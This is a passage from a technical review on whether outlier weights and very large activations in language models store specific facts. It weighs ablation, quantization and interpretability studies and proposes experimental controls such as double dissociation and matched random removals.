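| None | 90 | 70 | 90 | 70 |
| Outlier set A | 45 | 68 | 60 | 30 |
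| Outlier set B | 88 | 30 | 75 | 50 |
| Random weights | 89 | 69 | 89 | 69 |

If outliers store content, removing set A mainly lowers the capital score, and removing set B mainly lowers the composer score. If they give general support, removing either set lowers both scores, and the composer score always falls by a larger share. An experimenter who removed only set A would then see the composer score fall by more than half and the capital score by a third, and might wrongly conclude that set A stores facts about composers.

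Other outcomes are possible. Some outliers may do nothing measurable, and super weights may support the whole model while other outliers store facts.

### Controls

A double dissociation would be convincing only if the experiment also ruled out simpler causes. It would need these controls:

- The experimenter should remove equally many random weights from the same matrices. Since one weight of 0.8 has the same squared size as 1,600 weights of 0.02, a further control should remove enough ordinary weights to match the outliers' total squared size.
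- The comparison should disturb the layer's output equally. The experimenter can remove more ordinary weights, or add noise to them, until the output on everyday text changes as much as it does without the outliers. Otherwise the result may show only that a large disturbance does more harm than a small one.
- Each fact needs several test formats, such as an open question, a choice of answers and the probability of the correct answer. A damaged model may know an answer and still fail to produce it in the required form.
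- The other weights should keep the same precision throughout, because a refitted grid could even restore some facts.
- The subjects should be equally common in the training text, and the intact model should be equally sure of them, because noise of any kind tends to remove rare facts first.
- If the experimenter chooses outliers by their effect on some questions, the test should use different questions.

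The control for rarity matters because competition during training could make rare content fragile wherever the model stores it. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft et al., 2026) analyzes a simplified network that has room for N features and keeps those with the highest utility, which is the frequency of a task multiplied by the feature's contribution to that task. Features of rare tasks therefore tend to be the last it keeps. When the researchers withheld a rare task for 1,280 training steps at a time, narrow networks lost what they had learned about it, while wide networks kept more. They found a similar pattern in language models with 4 million to 4 billion weights, where only the larger ones learned the rare and complex tasks.

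Because rotation can turn an outlier into many ordinary weights, a thorough experiment would also remove the whole direction that the outlier amplifies.

### Outlier channels

*On the Analysis and Distillation of Emergent Outlier Properties* (Zhao, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes outlier channels as sparsely encoding critical knowledge. Zhao and colleagues studied T5, an older family of Google models, and Flan-T5, a version trained to follow instructions. They call a channel an outlier if its scaling factor in a normalization layer is more than three standard deviations from that layer's average. They remove the channel by setting its scaling factor to zero in every layer. Removing four of T5-11B's 1,024 channels changed only 192 of its 11 billion weights and lowered its average score by 14.7 points.

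Each of these 192 weights controls a whole channel for every token. An outlier in a down-projection connects one hidden number to only one channel, so removing it would normally have much less effect. The scores also come from four classification tests, none of which requires the model to supply a fact. In MNLI and RTE, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. In QNLI it judges whether a sentence answers a question, and in SST-2 whether a film review is positive.

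The results for Flan-T5-Small, the smallest instruction-following model, happen to include a comparison with nearly equal overall damage:

| Channels removed | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | SST-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 74.0 | 60.3 | 87.3 | 66.0 |
| 4 outlier channels | 38.2 | 60.6 | 51.6 | 85.1 | 58.9 |
| 100 other channels, chosen at random | 37.5 | 71.0 | 50.5 | 82.3 | 60.3 |
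| Score from guessing | 33 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 46 |

On three of the tests, removing four outlier channels had almost the same effect as removing 100 random ones. On QNLI, removing the outlier channels lowered the score by ten points more. This could mean the outlier channels hold something specific, but random removals gave erratic results on that test. Removing 20 random channels left the QNLI score at 67.2, lower than after removing 100.

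In the next larger model, Flan-T5-Base, removing 20 outlier channels reduced scores on three sentence-comparison tests (MNLI, QNLI and RTE) to the level of guessing. It lowered the score on SST-2, which tests whether a model can tell if a review is positive, only from 92.3 to 86.5. Removing 384 random channels also reduced the first three scores to guessing and left SST-2 above it, at 65.9. The uneven drop therefore doesn't show that the outlier channels held the skill of comparing sentences. Judging reviews seems to be less easily disrupted, which is consistent with the general-support hypothesis.

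Models also differ in how much they depend on outlier channels. Removing 100 outlier channels brought the second-largest Flan-T5 model close to guessing on most tests, with an average of 50.2, while the largest still scored 83.4. Zhao and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a large one, most closely in its outlier channels. The better results confirm that these channels are useful, but not that they hold particular skills, since imitating channels that support every task would help too.

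Kovaleva and colleagues removed two channels from BERT, and each mattered most to a different test. This is the closest result to a double dissociation for outliers, although BERT could learn both tests almost as well without those channels.

### Very large activations

A sharper contrast between kinds of task comes from attention. Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, altered activations instead of weights. Many recent models use rotary position encoding, which marks a token's position by rotating its query and key vectors. In such models, a few entries of those vectors are more than five times the average for their attention head. The researchers replaced the largest entries with an average value while the model read the prompt, then let it write its answer normally. The table gives the percentage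 of correct answers before and after the change:

| Model | School mathematics | Finding a passkey in the prompt | Judging film reviews | Facts about cities | Facts about art |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 81.3 → 15.1 | 100 → 0 | 94.7 → 1.8 | 99.7 → 76.4 | 84.0 → 68.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 76.9 → 4.0 | 100 → 0 | 95.4 → 11.0 | 99.4 → 88.2 | 93.5 → 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.6 → 16.1 | 100 → 1 | 96.8 → 6.5 | 97.7 → 81.5 | 96.0 → 69.5 |

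Jin and colleagues conclude that the large values matter more for understanding the prompt than for recalling stored facts. If the same were true of outlier weights, that would be evidence against the idea that they mainly store facts. Jin and colleagues also report that GPTQ, which does not treat these values specially, harmed performance on the prompt-based tasks but largely preserved recall. Sathyanarayanan and Xu found the reverse when they compared recall with reading, although they rounded activations and did not count mathematics as reading.

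The contrast is probably smaller than it looks. The models lost between 9 and 30 points across all the factual tests, including those on sport, technology and celebrities. The questions about cities ask for yes or no, so if half the answers are yes, the models lost between 23% and 47% of their margin over guessing on those questions. On film reviews, guessing between positive and negative would score about 50%, so scores of 2% to 11% suggest that the models mostly stopped giving either answer. A model can fail in that way even if it understood the review.

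As a control, Jin and colleagues replaced the smallest entries with the average. This changed the scores very little, but it also changes the vectors far less than replacing the largest entries does. A fairer comparison would be to spread noise over the ordinary entries that changes the vectors as much as replacing the largest entries does.

A model can also learn to do without these large values. *Massive Activations in DroPE* reports the same test on a model recalibrated to work without rotary position encoding. Replacing the large values destroyed the original model's ability to find a passkey but did not affect the recalibrated model's.

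The massive activations in the residual stream are even less likely to hold individual facts, because their values barely depend on the text. Sun and colleagues compare them to bias terms, which are fixed numbers that a network adds regardless of its input. A number that is the same for every question cannot indicate which question the model is answering, although every answer may depend on it. Qiu similarly argues in *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models* that a few outliers rescale all the other values. Both accounts describe outliers as supporting the model's computation in general, and they cover the super weights that create massive activations but not the many other large weights.

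### Protecting the weights that one task needs

If weights specialize, a quantizer that protects the right ones should preserve one task better than another. Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Circuit Quantization*, tested individual weights in this way. Their method gives each weight the score

|w| · |g| · |ŵ − w|,

where w is the weight, ŵ its rounded value and g the gradient of the loss on examples of the task. The method keeps the highest-scoring weights in 16 bits, usually about 0.35% of them, and rounds the rest with GPTQ. Xiao and colleagues call the protected weights outliers, but a weight's size is only one of the three factors.

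They also tried simpler rules on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scores 66.5% on the MMLU exam questions before quantization:

| Rule for choosing the protected weights | MMLU at two bits | MMLU at three bits |
|---|---|---|
| None protected | 26.8 | 56.3 |
| Size alone | 33.0 | 59.8 |
| Gradient alone | 42.7 | 62.1 |
| Size times gradient | 47.9 | 63.3 |
| Gradient times rounding change | 47.8 | 63.2 |
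| All three factors | 49.2 | 63.9 |

Protecting the largest weights helped, but less than any other rule in the table. Part of that gain may have come from finer quantization steps for the remaining weights. Size was more useful when multiplied by the gradient, which raised the two-bit score by about five points. The product estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero, so a large weight ranks high only if the task is sensitive to it.

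To see whether the protection was specific to a task, Xiao and colleagues tested the model on humanities questions after choosing weights with three different kinds of text. The unquantized model scores 63.4% on these questions:

| Text used for calibration | GPTQ alone, three bits | Weights protected, three bits | Weights protected, two bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities questions | 51.2 | 60.2 | 48.0 |
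| Science and mathematics questions | 44.9 | 59.9 | 37.6 |
| WikiText | 41.7 | 56.5 | 31.2 |

At three bits, protecting weights chosen for science preserved performance on the humanities almost as well as protecting weights chosen for the humanities. At two bits, the science weights did ten points worse, which would fit the hypothesis that outlier weights hold specific knowledge. But the text used to choose the protected weights also guides GPTQ as it rounds all the others, and the column for GPTQ alone shows that the choice of text has a large effect on this rounding. An experiment could separate the two effects by calibrating GPTQ on one fixed text and changing only which weights are protected. The comparison also covers only performance on the humanities. A double dissociation would also require weights chosen for the humanities to protect science less well than weights chosen for science.

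The choice of calibration text matters much less at four bits than at three. With GPTQ alone, calibrating on GSM8K's school mathematics instead of general web text raised the GSM8K score from 17.5% to 52.0% at three bits, but only from 62.6% to 65.0% at four. Calibrating on exam questions raised the four-bit MMLU score by 0.7 points.

Task-specific protection can help without special treatment of individual weights. In *You Had One Job*, LeVi, Lapid and colleagues (2025) use prompts from a task to decide which whole layers should get more bits, and report better results than task-independent methods in most settings. Because a layer contains both outliers and ordinary weights, this gain does not show which of them mattered for the task.

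### What the smallest weights contribute

Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) tested the smallest weights, rather than the outliers, by removing them. In *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, they argue that these seemingly useless weights encode knowledge that difficult tasks need. In one test, Vicuna-7B, an early chat model, answered TriviaQA questions with a supporting text of varying length or with none. Accuracy fell as they removed more weights, and it fell most on the hardest version, which had no supporting text.

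Further training did not fully repair the damage. Yin and colleagues removed the small weights from RoBERTa, then let the model relearn them while it trained on a new task. This model did worse than one that kept its original small weights, even when those weights were frozen during training. The trained values of the small weights therefore mattered, not only the extra capacity they gave the model.

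This result has limited implications for large weights. Yin and colleagues say the knowledge in high-magnitude weights is enough for simple tasks, but in their experiments "high-magnitude" includes all but roughly the smallest 10–15% of weights. Nearly all the weights this includes are ordinary. The researchers did not remove the largest weights for comparison, and the order in which tasks failed could reflect general damage, which would probably make harder tasks fail first.

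Four-bit rounding sets many small weights to zero. If a group of weights follows a bell curve and its largest weight is 2.8 standard deviations from zero, the rounding step is 0.4 standard deviations and about 16% of the weights round to zero. An outlier in the group widens the step, so more weights round to zero. This could be one way an outlier makes the model lose knowledge that the outlier does not hold.

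Yin and colleagues did not find the same orderly decline with GPTQ, however. For closed-book questions, the rank correlation between compression and accuracy loss was 0.996 for pruning and 0.799 for quantization. When the model was given a fifth of the supporting text, the correlations were 0.987 and 0.316. Quantizers usually change precision by whole bits, so the quantization correlations may be based on only a few settings.

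### Selective losses without a role for size

Two experiments produced losses that were clearly selective, and neither chose weights by size. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, removed directions from the feed-forward matrices of OLMo-2-7B. They ran about 20 million tokens through the model and recorded the inputs to each matrix and the gradients at its outputs. From these they found a set of input directions **v**<sub>j</sub> and output directions **u**<sub>i</sub>, and rewrote the matrix as

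W = Σ<sub>i,j</sub> C<sub>ij</sub> **u**<sub>i</sub> **v**<sub>j</sub><sup>⊤</sup>.

Each term is a full matrix multiplied by a single number, C<sub>ij</sub>. The curvature of a term is λ<sub>i</sub>μ<sub>j</sub>, where λ<sub>i</sub> is the mean squared gradient along the output direction and μ<sub>j</sub> is the mean squared input along the input direction. It is analogous to the Fisher score of a single weight, but applies to a pattern that covers the whole matrix. Merullo and colleagues kept the terms with the highest curvature and deleted the rest.

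The edited model reproduced much less of its training text word for word. It also became worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, but stayed about as good at logical reasoning and at answering questions from a supplied passage. Performance fell most on tasks whose inputs had most strongly activated the deleted terms.

Memorized content lies where the average curvature is low, even though the loss on each memorized passage is very sensitive to certain weight changes, because each passage is sensitive in a different direction. Suppose that 1,000 passages each have a curvature of 1 in their own direction and zero in the others'. The average curvature in each of those directions is 0.001. A direction that all the passages share, with a curvature of only 0.1 for each, then appears 100 times as important.

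Each deleted term contains a small part of many weights, and the experiment did not measure how much the deletions changed the outliers. The result suggests that quantization could harm recall even if outliers have no special role, because GPTQ's errors in rarely used combinations of inputs could overlap with the directions that Merullo and colleagues deleted. Nobody has yet shown this overlap, and the study of OLMo-2 removed directions without rounding any weights.

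Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, come closest to a double-dissociation design. They looked for neurons in Llama-2 that respond to a type of fact, such as a company's chief executive or a person's mother, regardless of which company or person the question is about. For each of 12 types, they ranked the neurons by how well their activity distinguished questions of that type from the others. They then set the outputs of the top 3,000 to zero and tested the model on 50 facts about people or things not used in the ranking.

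Silencing the selected neurons lowered accuracy for most types of fact, whereas silencing 3,000 random neurons made little difference. The test facts were new, so the selected neurons must have contributed to the type of fact and not only to the examples the researchers used to find them. Random neurons are an imperfect control, since many may be inactive on these questions. Comparing types is more informative because each set of neurons was active on at least one kind of factual question.

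That comparison showed considerable overlap. The sets for mothers and fathers shared 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons, and silencing the neurons for fathers also reduced accuracy on mothers. Silencing the neurons for an athlete's sport reduced accuracy on the athlete's playing position, but silencing those for position did not reduce accuracy on sport. Silencing also had some effects across subjects with no obvious connection, such as the constellation of a star and the continent of a landmark. In the smaller model, silencing the neurons for one type of fact sometimes improved accuracy on another.

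Even within a type, the model rarely lost every fact. Silencing more neurons removed more of the facts, so each type seems to depend on many neurons that contribute unequally to different facts. The 3,000 neurons are 0.36% of the feed-forward neurons in the seven-billion-weight model, but each has at least 4,096 incoming weights, so silencing them disabled at least 12 million weights at a time. Selective loss after disabling that many weights does not imply that disabling a single large weight could cause the same loss. Liu and colleagues chose neurons by their activity and did not test whether those neurons have unusually large weights.

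### Several routes to the same fact

Even if an outlier helps a model recall a fact, the model may still recall it without the outlier. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied which layers a model needs to answer prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They replaced the activations for "Angela Merkel" in some layers with those for "Bill Gates". If the model still answered "German", it did not need those layers to process the name.

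They applied this method to 2,000 facts in each of two models. The shortest routes they found averaged 5.9 steps in Llama 3.1 8B and 8.0 in Qwen3 8B, counting the initial token embedding, so no single layer supplied a typical fact. For 80% of the facts in Llama and 83% in Qwen, they also found an alternative route that used a different set of layers. The alternatives were longer and ended deeper in the model. For about a third of the prompts, the early part of one route worked with the later part of the other.

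The method alters activations and whole layers, so it does not locate a fact in any weight. Hochman and colleagues also caution that a model may not use the alternative routes without intervention. The routes may share some layers, and an outlier in a shared layer could still be indispensable. But their results make it harder to interpret experiments in which a model keeps a fact after losing an outlier. The outlier may have had no connection with the fact, or the model may have reached the fact by another route.

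An experimenter can also make the opposite mistake of treating part of a model as the store of a fact because it strongly influences the answer. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, examined the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small, a much older model with 124 million weights. Balogh tested 20 factual prompts with an established method that identifies "knowledge neurons" by using gradients to find the neurons that most affect a correct answer. Eight neurons were among the 20 most influential in at least 16 of the prompts, although the prompts asked for unrelated facts. If those neurons stored the answers, they should have varied from fact to fact.

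Removing each prompt's 20 most influential neurons made the correct answer more probable, by 8 percentage points on average. Balogh concludes that these neurons push the model towards common words such as "the" and "and", and that earlier layers have already supplied the facts. The finding concerns one layer of one small model, but researchers studying outliers could easily make the same mistake of treating a weight's influence on an answer as evidence that it stores the fact. A large weight that adjusts every answer will strongly affect the answer to any factual question an experimenter asks.

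In the same layer, a neuron's contribution to the size of the output can be a poor indicator of its importance. On the 11% of tokens where a particular signal neuron is highly active, five neurons account for 54% of the size of the layer's output. Removing them raised perplexity only from 31.79 to 31.86. Removing another ten neurons, which account for 23% of the output's size, raised it to 32.20.

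### Removing ordinary large weights

Removing large weights did little harm in two studies. Yu and colleagues zeroed 7,000 of them in Llama-7B but spared the super weight, and Subramanian and colleagues zeroed two in each of five other models. In those five, accuracy on Winogrande changed by at most 0.3 points.

Subramanian and colleagues also examined the largest changes that training makes when a model learns a task. They trained a compact correction to the attention matrices of OLMo-1B on ARC-Easy, found the 1,000 positions where the correction was largest, and trained again with those positions frozen. Accuracy averaged 62.77%, compared with 62.72% when every position could change, so the model could evidently learn the task without large changes at those positions. The experiment does not show whether the finished correction would still work if its values at those positions were removed.

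These studies count against the idea that ordinary large weights support everything the model does. But none of them scored individual facts before and after removing such weights, so they cannot rule out that a few of the weights store something specific. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model can store two bits of knowledge per weight. At that rate, 7,000 weights could hold 14,000 bits, or about 1,700 facts that each contain as much information as a choice among 300 universities. A model of Llama-7B's size could hold about a million times as many. If a test covered 10,000 of the model's facts, chosen at random, it would have about a 1% chance of including any stored in those 7,000 weights.

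A better experiment would test the facts that an outlier is most likely to affect. A weight in column *c* of a down-projection changes the output only when hidden number *c* is not zero. The experimenter could search a large text collection for passages that make this number unusually large, write questions about the facts in them, and compare the model's answers with and without the outlier. To test for a double dissociation, the experimenter would also write questions from passages that activate a different outlier's column, then check whether removing each outlier mainly harms answers to its own questions.

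If the removal test did show that outliers hold specific facts, the experimenter would need to repeat it with each outlier set to the rounded or clipped value that a real quantizer assigns, while keeping every other weight in 16 bits.
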